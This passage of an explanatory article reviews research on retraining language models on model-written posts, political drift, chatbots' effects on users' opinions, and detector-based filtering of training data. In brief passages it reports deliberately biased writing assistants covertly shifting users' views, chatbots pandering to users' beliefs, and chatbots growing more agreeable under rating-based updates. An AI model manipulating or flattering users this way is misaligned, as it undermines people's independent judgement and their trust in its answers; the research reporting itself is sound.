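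Simple arithmetic accounts for the small effect at 1/16. Suppose a model's posts always have 90% of the variety of the posts it learned from, and ignore any difference in subject between human and synthetic posts. If human posts have variety *V* and the synthetic share is *r*, the variety *v* of the models' posts settles where

*v = 0.9 × [(1 − r)V + rv]*

The first model, trained only on human posts, has a variety of 0.9*V*. Solving for *v* and dividing by that figure gives

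*(1 − r) / (1 − 0.9r)*

This is 99.3% at a share of 1/16, 97% at 1/4 and 91% at 1/2. At low shares, nearly all the loss happens in the first copy, and retraining adds little because human posts keep replenishing the pool.

The formula doesn't explain the plateau, because it gives 77% at a share of 3/4 and keeps falling. It fits the results on Wikipedia paragraphs even less well, since the largest losses there came at intermediate shares. Kovač and colleagues suspect that models learn more readily from text that resembles what they would have written. If so, when half the posts are synthetic, a model would learn mostly from that half, which is a small amount of text. At higher shares, it would still learn mostly from synthetic posts, but there would be more of them.

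They tested the idea with a toy model that learned how often each whole number appeared in its data. They gave it a preference for even numbers and removed all the even numbers from the "human" data. Variety was again lowest at intermediate shares, and the dip disappeared when they removed the preference. A similar preference might explain the plateau on tweets, though they didn't test that.

### Differences between sites

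The forum that posts come from doesn't reliably predict how well they hold up under retraining. One of the two Reddit collections lost both quality and variety. The other, from 50 high-quality communities, lost only a little of either, as did a collection of tweets by US senators.

To find out why, Kovač and colleagues divided four of the collections into 800 clusters of similar texts and ran two chains on each. Clusters with more varied wording tended to lose more. Clusters of better-written text tended to lose less, and in several of the analyses, clusters with more varied meaning did too. A local dispute could have the unfavourable combination of varied wording and similar meaning, with forty residents arguing about one street in forty styles. But the clusters were far larger than a forum thread, and these findings are correlations.

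The researchers then trained models on Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia together and had them write separately for each site. They checked whether six properties of the human text from each site, such as its length and quality, predicted the losses on any of the three. Of 21 statistically significant predictors, only three linked a property of one site's text to losses on another site.

Of the 36 possible links within a site, 18 were significant, compared with three of the 72 between sites. At the 5% threshold the researchers used, chance alone would produce between three and four significant results among 72. The three links between sites are therefore no evidence that text from one site affects what a model writes for another.

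If different kinds of text are this separate, a model's forum posts depend more on the synthetic share of the forum posts in its training set than on the synthetic share of the whole set. Many generated shop pages might then do little harm to the range of opinion. But the experiment tracked properties such as length and quality from site to site, not particular opinions. The models were also told to write a tweet, a Reddit post or a Wikipedia paragraph, which makes it easy to keep the three apart. Someone who asks a chatbot about car-free streets doesn't name a site, and the answer may draw on all of them.

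### Extreme tweets give way to neutral ones

For politics, Kovač and colleagues used nearly 95,000 tweets that US senators posted in 2021. Llama 3.3 70B scored each tweet from 0 (radical left-wing) to 100 (radical right-wing). The researchers made five starting collections, ranging from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing, and ran chains on each.

Over the generations, the share of extreme tweets fell and the share of neutral ones rose, while the shares of moderately left-wing and moderately right-wing tweets stayed roughly the same. Few of the new tweets were non-political, so this shift wasn't simply a move away from politics.

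The average lean moved in three different ways. When the senators' tweets leaned strongly to either side, the models' tweets ended up closer to the centre. A moderate lean to the left grew stronger, and a moderate lean to the right turned into a lean to the left. These sound like three processes, but a single pull towards a point slightly left of centre would produce all of them. In this invented example, the pull is towards 40 and halves every distance from it:

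| Average of the human tweets | Average after retraining | Effect on the lean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | Reduced |
| 45 | 42.5 | Amplified |
| 55 | 47.5 | Reversed |
| 90 | 65 | Reduced |

Retraining halves the gap between any two starting points, whether it makes the models more or less biased. Someone who checked only for increased bias would get a different answer from each starting collection and could miss the narrowing they share.

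Kovač and colleagues think there may be two tendencies, one towards neutral statements and one towards the left. When they excluded neutral tweets, the tilt to the left became stronger. This tilt also appeared, with small differences in strength, when they built whole chains from just one of the four base models.

This is the most direct evidence that retraining on social text narrows political expression, but the measure is crude. The researchers compared the judge's quality ratings with people's and found a correlation of about 0.5, similar to that of an established automatic judge. They report no such comparison for political lean. The extremity score may also reflect tone, not just position. A senator who calls a bill "a disgrace" and one who has "concerns" about it may both vote against it, so some of the shift could be softer wording, like the chatbot's softening of the Mill Street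 comment. A single left-to-right scale also can't capture unusual proposals, so a view like closing the street only on market days could vanish without changing any of these figures.

### Where the pull comes from

Research on how people pass on language offers an explanation for the direction of the drift. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a theorem about chains of learners who each learn from the previous one's output. If the learners reason by Bayes' rule and share prior assumptions, the chain ends up reflecting those assumptions, whatever the first learner saw. In experiments, people learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. The chains settled on a straight upward line within four generations at most, regardless of the starting data.

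A language model's closest equivalent to prior assumptions is what the base model tends to write. Every generation in the senators experiment started from a fresh base model, so each one could shift the tweets a little further towards those tendencies. The new human tweets had the opposite effect, which would explain why the chains moved only part of the way.

Guo, Wu and Yiu also ran their own retraining chains, with two 7-billion-parameter models and 50,000 passages per generation. Rare forms disappeared before common ones, and irregular word forms gave way to regular ones in English, German and Turkish. Retraining therefore affects larger models and text in other languages too, although this experiment measured grammar and sentence structure rather than opinions.

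If drift follows a model's habits, models with different habits should drift in different directions. GPT-2, an older model that OpenAI released in 2019, did drift differently, to the right. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had it continue passages from 1,518 political articles, divided equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning American outlets. A classifier labelled 46.8% of the articles GPT-2 wrote before any fine-tuning as right-leaning, 47.9% as centrist and about 5% as left-leaning. The right-leaning share grew over the generations of retraining, but by the tenth the text was mostly incoherent, so the later labels don't mean much.

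In that first version of the paper, mixing in 10% of the real articles, or keeping all the earlier text, stopped the drift to the right. In the published version (2025), the bias kept growing even where such measures limited model collapse. The later finding deserves more weight, so keeping old text may protect a model's quality but not its political balance.

Wang and colleagues also show with a simulation that this kind of drift doesn't need sampling error. Put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. Real opinions centre on 0.5, with a density proportional to *x(1 − x)*. The model starts with a lean, and its density is proportional to *x²(1 − x)*, which centres on 0.6. When the model learns, it gives more weight to the data it already considers likely. If that weight is simply the model's own density, the result is the product of the two:

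*x³(1 − x)²*

The average is now 0.57. The next model learns from text with this density and also weights it by the same density, which squares it. That gives *x⁶(1 − x)⁴*, with an average of 0.58, and another round gives 0.59. The standard deviation falls from 0.22 for the real opinions to 0.17, 0.14 and 0.10. After three rounds, the average has moved by less than a tenth of the scale, but the spread has more than halved. When the simulated model weighted all data equally, neither changed. Weighting text by its density amounts to a preference for familiar text, which Kovač and colleagues also suspect in their Wikipedia chains.

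Ordinary tests might not reveal such a change. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found that retraining strengthened a model's associations between professions and demographic groups before its general performance got much worse, and while its predictions of the training text were still improving.

### Beliefs that researchers planted

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of the 2026 experiments to tracking opinions. The researchers gave models one of seven traits. Some were beliefs, such as pessimism about NVIDIA shares or a low view of human nature, and others were manners of speaking, such as a gushing mysticism. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the altered model's output, trained another copy on the output of that one, and so on. A smaller OpenAI model scored how strongly the answers showed the trait,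 from 1 to 100.

The traits mostly held steady or faded. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points above the starting level in the fourth round or later. This happened in 12 of the 270 runs in which models learned from free-form documents, the setting most like web text. Small changes often prevented it. A model trained on conversations became more superstitious when the researchers had planted the trait with 24 examples, but lost nearly all of the trait when they had used 26. Ten repeats of one such run with new random seeds produced no amplification.

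Roe and colleagues regard this as good news for safety, since a harmful trait is unlikely to grow stronger by accident. It is less reassuring for the range of opinion. If a planted belief is one that the original model wouldn't normally express, its fading is an example of a rare view disappearing. Training on more examples helped the traits last, in some cases for at least 20 rounds. But the score measures only the strength of one trait, so a model could keep a belief at full strength while losing every competing view.

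Preference training gave a different result. The researchers taught each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. When every round continued from the previous model's parameters, traits often grew round after round, and the answers stayed fairly coherent, although their sentences got much shorter. The growth mostly disappeared when every round restarted from the original model.

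Most of the retraining experiments on social text restart from a base model, so they don't test continued training of the same model, where Roe and colleagues saw the most amplification. A company that keeps updating one chatbot on its users' ratings would be closer to that setup. If users reward agreement, for example, the chatbot might become more agreeable with every update, whatever share of posts on the web is written by models.

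### Many models, one pool

A real forum gets posts from several companies' models. Yangze Liu and Zhongyi Han simulated this situation in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*. In each generation, they started again from the base versions of eight models from six organisations and trained them all on one shared pool. They varied the share of the pool that came from one model, Microsoft's Phi-2, between 12.5% (an equal share) and 90%.

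With equal shares, the models' use of 20 very common words, such as "the" and "of", fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words in five generations. The researchers' settings for generating text caused this fall, which could be mistaken for severe damage from retraining. To prevent repetition, they had penalised words that a text had already used, and texts repeat common words most. Without the penalties, the rate started at 302 per thousand and rose. The models also began to repeat themselves so much that by the fourth generation a filter was rejecting about half of their texts.

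Each experiment used different sampling settings. Kovač and colleagues generated posts at a high temperature while excluding the least likely words, and Guo and colleagues used lower temperatures. None of the experiments reproduces a person asking a commercial chatbot for help with a comment. They are therefore better evidence that small preferences build up over generations than they are of the direction in which real models will drift.

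Phi-2 slowed the other models' drift when it wrote 90% of the pool, but even then it didn't draw them towards its own style. After five generations, they had changed about as much as models with equal shares had after two or three, probably because Phi-2's writing changed so little. Qwen3, a Chinese model, didn't slow the others when it wrote half the pool. Human text, as described earlier, also slowed the drift. Liu and Han point out that a dominant model might have more influence if the others kept their parameters from one generation to the next.

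Whether the eight models became more alike depends on which embedding model is used to measure the distance between them. The average distance fell from 0.101 to 0.021 with all-mpnet-base-v2, which is trained to compare meanings, but stayed about the same with DeBERTa-v3. Both methods compare the average text of one model with that of another, so neither measures how many views a single model expresses.

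Hodel and West divided a collection of Wikipedia articles among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, and each copy trained on its own part. After each round, they pooled everything the copies had written, shuffled it and divided it among them again. A single model with all the data did best over the first two or three rounds. Over ten rounds, four models did best, and with a larger model the best number rose to 16. Larger models also deteriorated more when they trained alone. Replacing a tenth of the synthetic text with original articles improved the results but hardly changed the best number of models.

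Their explanation is that a model learns little from text like its own, while text from a model with different training can still contain something new. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) reports a similar benefit from fine-tuning on the output of several models, which helped preserve the variety of the tuned model's writing. A forum whose members use five different chatbots may therefore be better training material than a forum where everyone uses the same chatbot, though neither experiment was about opinion.

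### Why one-sixteenth is not a safe limit

One-sixteenth, or 6.25%, is above the few per cent of Reddit posts that researchers attributed to models in 2024 and well below the 24% estimated for web pages in 2026. These figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that forums are safe or that the wider web isn't.

The sixteenth in the experiment is 250 of every 4,000 posts, and the researchers used such posts only to fine-tune models already trained on an enormous amount of other text. The models were small by current standards, and the posts were all in English. Nobody knows what effect the same share would have in the full training of a large model. The web estimate also counts pages that a model only edited, many of which still contain a person's opinion.

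The synthetic posts also differed from model-written posts on real forums. They came from fine-tuned base models without the post-training that makes chatbots' answers so similar. If ordinary chatbot posts made up a sixteenth of the training data, they might narrow a model's range of opinions more than the same share of these posts did. But people who use chatbots to write posts often supply their own opinions, and nobody did that for the models in the experiment.

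Even within the experiment, the synthetic share at which quality fell sharply varied. It was 1/4 for the tweets that the judge rated highest and 1/8 for lower-rated ones. On Reddit, the quality of the original posts made no clear difference. A developer therefore couldn't apply a single limit to the whole web.

"Almost no change" also refers to averages over 250 posts. The disappearance of a rare view would barely change such averages, so the result at 1/16 doesn't rule that out.

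Finally, people wrote the other fifteen-sixteenths of the tweets before chatbots were widely used. On a forum in 2026, some of the people who write their own posts have already asked a chatbot about the topic, so their posts may do less to restore the range of opinion in the training data.

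## Whether people who use models come to think more alike

Retraining experiments don't include people, so they can't show whether the people who write new posts still disagree. Other researchers have studied people directly, but many compare what people write with and without a model, which doesn't show what the writers believe. The experiments that come closest to answering this question ask people for their opinions.

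### Writing with a biased assistant

AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes a study that Maurice Jakesch and colleagues presented that year, the first to show that writing with a language model can sway the writer's own view. Most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased, and the effect appeared again when the team changed the topic. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, one of the researchers, said that co-writing feels more like "expressing my own thoughts with some aid" than like being persuaded.

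Members of the same team then ran two more experiments with a total of 2,582 people. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, asked 1,485 of them to write a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without help. A second group saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had told to favour testing. Suggestions of about 24 words appeared as people typed, and they could accept them with the tab key. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

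Everyone then gave an opinion on a five-point scale. Dolan reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) that people who had seen suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who wrote alone, or about an eighth of the scale's range. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so writing with the assistant had some influence beyond its arguments. The roughly 30% of people who saw suggestions but accepted none also shifted.

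In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some wrote with suggestions from GPT-4, which leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. These people again moved towards the assistant's position, while those who wrote alone didn't. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, made no difference. About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

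Warnings have worked better in other studies. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that chatbots arguing against people's misconceptions are less persuasive when people think the chatbots are politically biased. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), people sorted items with help from a biased AI. A general warning made them less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later worked alone, but in one of the experiments it didn't stop them from following the AI's wrong suggestions while those were on screen. Perhaps people can resist an argument once they recognise it as one, but find it harder to resist an AI's suggestion for finishing a sentence they are writing.

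Researchers deliberately biased these assistants and measured opinions soon after the writing. Ordinary answers can also affect opinions, though. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which accurate history summaries, written in reply to neutral questions, slightly shifted readers' opinions. Nobody knows whether shifts like these last for months or add up with repeated use.

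### When a shift narrows a group

If all the residents in the Mill Street dispute move half a point in the same direction, the average changes but the gaps between them don't. The gaps shrink only if residents who start farther from the model's position move more than those who start closer.

Even then, the residents have to use models that lean the same way. Suppose that opinions on the closure have a standard deviation σ, and that each resident moves a fraction *k* of the way towards the position of his or her own chatbot. The chatbots' positions have a standard deviation τ across residents, and ρ is the correlation between a resident's opinion and his or her chatbot's position. The new standard deviation of opinion is

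*√[(1 − k)²σ² + k²τ² + 2k(1 − k)ρστ]*

With σ = 1 and *k* = ¼, the outcome depends on who uses what:

| Chatbots in use | Standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|
| All at the same position | 0.75 |
| Half at 1 and half at 5, regardless of the user's opinion | 0.90 |
| Half at 1 and half at 5, partly matched to the user's opinion (ρ = 0.5) | 1.09 |

Every resident is swayed to the same degree in all three rows, but in the last row the town ends up more divided than it began. An experiment that gives everyone an assistant with the same bias can't distinguish these cases, because it tests only the first.

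Residents could end up in the last row without picking a chatbot that suits their politics, since a single chatbot may adapt to each of them. *AI Pandering* (2026) points out that chatbots, unlike search engines, adapt their answers to what a user has already said, so they could tailor information to the user's beliefs. Similarly, in Thejaswi and colleagues' equations, models that adapt to each author can leave authors' writing styles permanently different.

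In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people discussed a contested motion with a chatbot that took the other side. Their opinions moved only 0.12 points more than those of people who read fixed statements, a difference that could easily be chance. The chatbot's stated position moved by 1.2 points. The average gap between person and chatbot fell from about 3.5 points to 1.7, mostly because the chatbot shifted. Someone who measured only agreement between users and chatbots would report strong convergence, though the people had hardly changed their minds.

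A chatbot that keeps disagreeing with people can make their views less polarised. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, found this in two experiments with 1,035 participants, where chatbots argued against people's most polarised views. Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, expects a similar effect from the chatbots people already use. He tested them against a large set of survey answers and found that they all nudged users towards moderate positions. But he studied only the conversations and didn't track anyone's opinions afterwards.

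### The spread of opinion before and after a chat

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured the spread of opinion directly in a large experiment. The 4,088 American participants used a 0-to-10 scale to give their views on policy proposals about taxes, voting, energy and AI. Three-quarters of them then discussed the proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, while the rest chatted with a model about travel. Afterwards, everyone answered the questions again.

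The researchers chose proposals that had already been through deliberative polls. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, argues in small groups and questions experts, and pollsters record their opinions before and after. That gave the experiment an unusually good comparison:

| Change in | After a deliberative poll | After a chat about the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of opinion | −0.13 | +0.10 to +0.11 |
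| Gap between average Democrat and average Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 |

On average, the chats shifted opinion on the proposals in much the same directions as the polls had, and about 44% of the people who discussed the proposals said the chat had changed their views. But the chats didn't bring opinions closer together as the polls did. If anything, opinions moved further apart, though the increase wasn't clearly larger than in the travel group (*p* = 0.07). This is weak evidence that chatbots widen disagreement and better evidence that one chat doesn't narrow it much.

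The researchers also found no reliable difference in how the six models changed people's opinions. So the models may well have leaned the same way, which should favour narrowing, but opinions still didn't converge. Perhaps the chatbots adapted to each user, or people took different things from similar answers. Participants' individual answers changed by about a point on average, although part of that must be ordinary inconsistency, since few people give the same number twice.

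The chats lasted about ten minutes, and half of the topics concerned how chatbots should behave, which people may not have had firm opinions about. A year of daily use could have a different effect. Still, anyone who expects convergence has to explain why these chats showed no sign of it.

### When agents join the discussion

People may also say more varied things when a model takes part in a conversation than when it writes their comments for them. Besides simulating Reddit threads, Chakraborty and colleagues ran a trial in November 2026 in which 221 American students spent four days discussing Thanksgiving memories and traditions on a purpose-built forum. Three of the nine threads had only human members, three also had generic AI agents, and three had humans and agents with personas. Each thread with agents had four, one of which got a chance to reply after every two human comments.

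The main effect of the agents was that fewer students went without a reply. In the human-only threads, 63% of the students who posted got no reply, compared with 27% alongside generic agents and 21% alongside agents with personas. The students' own posts were also more varied when agents were present, with an average pairwise similarity of 0.30 with generic agents and 0.31 with personas, compared with 0.40 in the human-only threads. Students in the human-only threads kept returning to football and Friendsgiving, a Thanksgiving meal with friends, while those with agents also wrote about games, films and other holidays.

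This is the opposite of what happened to the Mill Street comment, which lost the brother and the bag of cement when a chatbot edited it. The generic agents asked a question in 68% of their comments, and a question tends to draw out details of that kind, even if the agents' own comments aren't varied. When one student described a dog eating the family's Thanksgiving dinner, an agent asked whether enough was left to salvage the meal, and the student came back to continue the story.

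The evidence for this result is weak, however. Posts in a thread influence one another, so the trial effectively compares three threads with three threads. Even if every human-only thread had been more uniform than every thread with generic agents, chance would produce that ordering one time in 20. Chakraborty and colleagues give no significance test for the difference in similarity. They also chose a topic on which nobody needs to take a side. A thread can cover more holidays without containing more opinions, and a dispute between neighbours might go differently. The finding does show that "people plus models" covers different conditions, because asking a question and drafting an answer are different kinds of help.

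### Essays on the four-day week

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) chose a topic closer to a real dispute, the four-day working week. They had 398 people write at least 200 words on it, using the same four summaries of evidence, two favourable and two critical. One group wrote unaided and another had a Gemini chatbot throughout. Two more groups began with a version of the chatbot that tutored them but didn't write for them. Writers in one of these groups got the full chatbot once they had stated a position and a reason for it, while those in the other got it on a timetable copied from somebody else's session.

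People who had the full chatbot throughout took, on average, 47% of their final essay from it word for word, yet their essays were about as varied as everyone else's. The researchers measured variety by placing each essay as a point in an embedding space and averaging the squared distance from the centre of its group. The average was 0.179 for people writing alone, between 0.187 and 0.188 for the three groups with AI, and 0.065 for 100 essays that the model wrote by itself.

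The chatbot did shift the average essay. Along the main direction in which the essays differed, the average for the full-chatbot group was about a quarter of the way from the unaided essays to the model's own, compared with about 8% of the way for the group that had to state a position first.

Uneven use would explain how a group could move that far towards such a narrow cluster and lose no variety. Suppose a quarter of the group handed in essays like the model's and the rest wrote as people do unaided. Those essays would closely resemble one another, but they would also be far from the rest, which adds to the spread. On the study's figures, the two effects nearly cancel, and the total spread is about 0.18. If three-quarters of the group handed in essays like the model's, it would fall to about 0.13. Variety could therefore hold up well while heavy users are a minority and drop once they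 are most of the group.

(Real participants mixed the model's sentences with their own, so this is only a rough picture. Su and colleagues didn't test formally whether the groups were equally varied.)

The essays also don't show what their writers believed. An embedding records an essay's topic more reliably than its position, and someone who pastes in a paragraph about productivity may not be convinced by it.

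### Ideas in creative work

Su and colleagues cite earlier experiments with mixed results. In one, people who wrote arguments with InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, made more similar points than people who wrote alone. In another, seeing many AI-generated examples made people's ideas more varied as a group. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) and *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* analysed the same 19 studies of creative work, and both found a small overall increase in similarity.

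The effect was stronger on tasks that restricted what people could come up with than on open-ended ones. A debate about one street is fairly restricted, so the effect there may be closer to the larger one, although the studies cover stories, designs and slogans rather than disputes.

De Rooij and Biskjaer told PsyPost, in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, that using generative AI "can indeed lead people to think alike". That goes further than most of their evidence, which compares finished work. Two designers who submit the same chatbot-written slogan don't necessarily think alike. The researchers' additional analyses are more relevant because they suggest that the similarity may persist after people stop using the AI, which would mean that the people themselves had changed. They present this as a possibility, and it would concern people's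 ideas rather than their convictions.

### A year of real chats

Experiments last minutes or days, so Qiu and colleagues looked for slower changes in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They used a language model to pick out the concepts in the conversations and focused on the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. They then tracked how varied these concepts were in users' messages.

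Qiu and colleagues first tested whether variety fell over time, and the result depended on the model. Their main measure, lineage diversity, fell among people talking to GPT-4 and rose among those talking to GPT-3.5-turbo. When they included concepts of every kind, it fell for both groups. People may have been shifting some kinds of tasks to GPT-4, the more capable model, and others to GPT-3.5-turbo, the cheaper one, but the researchers doubt that this explains the difference on moral and political subjects.

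They then asked whether variety changed course when the site switched to a new version of a model, trained on more recent human data. For this they used a regression kink design, which works as follows:

1. Plot variety over time and mark the day of the switch.
2. Fit one trend to the period before that day and another to the period after it.
3. Compare the slopes. If variety was rising by 0.01 a month and then falls by 0.02 a month, the kink is −0.03.

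The method assumes that most other influences change gradually. A growing user base, or users slowly learning what a chatbot is good for, would bend the trend over weeks or months. A sharp bend on the day of the switch therefore suggests the switch caused it.

On the main measure, the trend in variety bent downwards at all three switches for which there was enough data. The change was statistically significant on all six measures for version 0613 of GPT-3.5-turbo, but on only two for version 0125, where variety appeared to rise on one of the other four. Among the most active 1% of users, whom the researchers followed individually, concepts tended to become less varied after each switch on all six measures, but the decline was significant on only two and narrowly missed significance on the main one (*p* = 0.07).

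Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A kink at the switch can be evidence that something changed, but it doesn't identify the cause, because new versions differ from old ones in many ways besides the age of their training data. For example, if post-training made a new version's answers more uniform, users' follow-up questions might become more uniform too, because users are responding to those answers. This could happen without a feedback loop or any change in users' views.

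The concepts also show what people discussed more than what they thought, whereas the researchers' theorem is about beliefs. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined three collections of chats, including WildChat, and found that politics was a recurring but minority subject, more common in longer conversations. It concludes that political use is more like working through a problem than looking something up. A student who wants help with an essay on abortion law adds a political concept to the data but may express no opinion. The WildChat results are therefore at most moderate evidence that the range of subjects people discussed narrowed.

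### Petitions and rewritten texts

The strongest evidence from real use is about wording. In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. The United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses this gap as a natural experiment, comparing how petitions changed in the three countries with how they changed in Australia over the same weeks. Anything that affected all four countries, such as the spread of ChatGPT, should cancel out.

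With the tool available, the average similarity between two petitions from the same week and country rose by 0.056, from 0.240. The researchers estimate that more than half of the petitions were AI-generated. If exactly half were, then a quarter of all pairs consisted of two AI-generated petitions, and if only those pairs became more alike, their similarity must have risen by about 0.22. The median length of a petition also rose by about 54 words, from 110, and titles began to use verbs like "implement" and "establish" in place of "stop" and "let".

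Petitioners still supplied the cause, and they may have asked for the same things as before in more uniform language. The similarity score combines subject and style, so it can't show whether the range of what people wanted narrowed.

Petitioners gained little from the change. Independent raters found petitions better written and more persuasive when petitioners had access to the tool, but those petitions were no more likely to attract ten signatures or a first comment. Thejaswi and colleagues' theory of style may explain why. In their theory, each author gains clarity by conforming to the common norm but doesn't consider what everyone else loses when a distinctive voice disappears, so authors conform more than is good for them as a group. The petition study didn't test this explanation, though it would fit a site where every petition has improved and none stands out.

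Sourati and colleagues found a similar change in style across many other kinds of writing. They analysed more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles and political speeches, and had three models rewrite thousands of human texts. Rewriting reduced variation in the complexity of the writing by 21% to 50%, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It also made an author's personal characteristics harder for software to work out from the text. In 87% of cases, the original and rewritten versions scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning.

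That last figure is reassuring about ideas but less so about opinions, because similarity scores can miss a change in which side a text takes or how strongly it argues. The 21% to 50% also describes what models do to a text when someone asks for a rewrite, not how much people's own writing has narrowed.

### Regular users' politics

The most direct test would be to follow regular users' political views for several years and see whether they converge. No known survey or panel from 2025 or 2026 does this. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a long-term field experiment, sets out two opposite predictions. If chatbots mirror their users' politics, regular use should make people more extreme. If they provide balanced information and counterarguments, it should make people less hostile to the other side.

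Surveys show how many people such an effect could reach. About half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center. Far fewer use them for politics. In Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information* (2025), 53% said they never used them for this purpose, and 14% said they did so several times a week. These answers probably leave out some influence, since people who ask for help with a history essay or a letter to the council may not count that as getting political information.

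A single survey couldn't show that chatbots made users more alike, because users might already have been more alike before they started using them. Researchers would need to survey the same people before and after they started, and they would need a lot of people. If users had moved a twentieth of the way towards a shared position, the standard deviation of their opinions would be 5% smaller. With 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users, the margin of error on the comparison of standard deviations is about 6%, so a survey could easily miss the change. Pew's sample of 5,119 adults, split roughly in half, would reduce the margin to about 4% at best.

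## Keeping human opinion in training data

Developers can try to keep model-written discussion out of training data through provenance filtering, which means choosing text by evidence of who or what wrote it. The evidence may be a comment's date, its style, a hidden mark, a signed record or the account that posted it.

### A cut-off date

The simplest way to filter out model-written text is by date, because the developer doesn't have to judge individual comments. Pages that an archive copied before late 2022 are almost entirely human-written, which is why Visokay and colleagues could check their detectors against old crawls. The filter should use the date the archive copied the page, because a site's owner can put any date on a page.

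But a cut-off excludes new disputes, like the one over Mill Street, along with people who have since joined a forum and any later changes of mind. For recent discussion, the developer needs another kind of evidence.

### Detectors

Statistical detectors look for differences between human and machine prose. Some, like Binoculars, measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Others are classifiers, small models trained on labelled examples of both kinds of text. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained three classifiers on a collection that included output from 27 language models. The one they chose was 94.8% accurate on text similar to its training data. Its accuracy fell to 86.1% on a harder test, which used kinds of human writing and a language model that were absent from that data. Companies keep releasing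 new models, so the text a filter has to classify in practice is often closer to the harder test.

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 forum comments, 5% of them model-written, and a detector that catches 90% of the model-written comments and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones:

| Written by | Collected | Discarded | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 950,000 | 9,500 | 940,500 |
| Models | 50,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 |

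The detector cuts the synthetic share from 5% to about 0.5% and discards 1% of the human comments. This tradeoff looks good when models wrote 5% of the comments, but it gets worse when they wrote less. If models had written only 0.5% of a million comments, the same detector would discard 4,500 model-written comments and 9,950 human ones.

Whether filtering preserves the range of human opinion also depends on whose comments the detector discards. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, warn that detectors may wrongly flag writing by some groups more often, such as people writing in a second language. One likely reason is that these writers use more common words and simpler sentences, which are easy for a language model to predict.

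Suppose second-language writers wrote 47,500 of the human comments, or 5%. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of their comments and about 0.5% of everyone else's, it still discards 9,500 human comments, an error rate of 1%. But half of those discarded comments are by second-language writers, whose share of the human text falls from 5% to 4.5%, so any view that only they hold also becomes rarer in that text.

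A one-tenth drop in a minority view's share is modest, but a detector that misclassifies 1% of human comments could cause much larger losses. If 2% of the human comments supported closing Mill Street only on market days, and all the mistakes fell on them, that view would lose half its comments. A view with 1% support could disappear completely. In both cases the developer would see the same 1% error rate.

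Developers can test for this by running the detector on comments from before late 2022 and comparing how often it flags each group of writers. They would need some information about the writers, which forums often don't record.

### Weighting instead of discarding

A filter doesn't have to make a yes-or-no decision. Drayson and colleagues used the detector's score to decide how often a text should appear in training. They tested this on two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, with Wikipedia articles as the human text:

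1. They fine-tuned a model on the articles, then gave it the first half of each passage and had it write the second half.
2. They mixed the resulting passages with human ones, without labels.
3. The detector estimated the probability *q* that a model had written each passage. The passage's weight was *(1 − q)ᵇ*, divided by the total for all passages, where *b* is at least 1 and a higher value penalises suspicious passages more.
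4. They drew a new training set at random according to these weights. It was one and a half times the size of the pool, and no passage could appear more than ten times.
5. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on that set and repeated the process for nine generations.

If *b* is 2, a passage with a *q* of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.81 before the division, and one with a *q* of 0.9 gets 0.01. The second is 81 times less likely to be drawn, so a wrongly suspected human comment would become rare in training but could still appear.

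Models trained on the whole pool got worse over the generations, while models trained on the weighted samples didn't. By the end, the weighted chains' perplexity was 1.5% to 26% lower. Their wording was also less repetitive, except when GPT-2 sampled freely from its own probabilities. There the unweighted chain scored slightly higher for variety, but only because it had started producing rambling text unlike human writing.

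When human and synthetic passages were equally common, the weighted models did better than models trained only on the human passages, the set a perfect detector would have kept. Drayson and colleagues take this as a sign that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. The weighted sample was also larger than the human set, which may explain part of the advantage.

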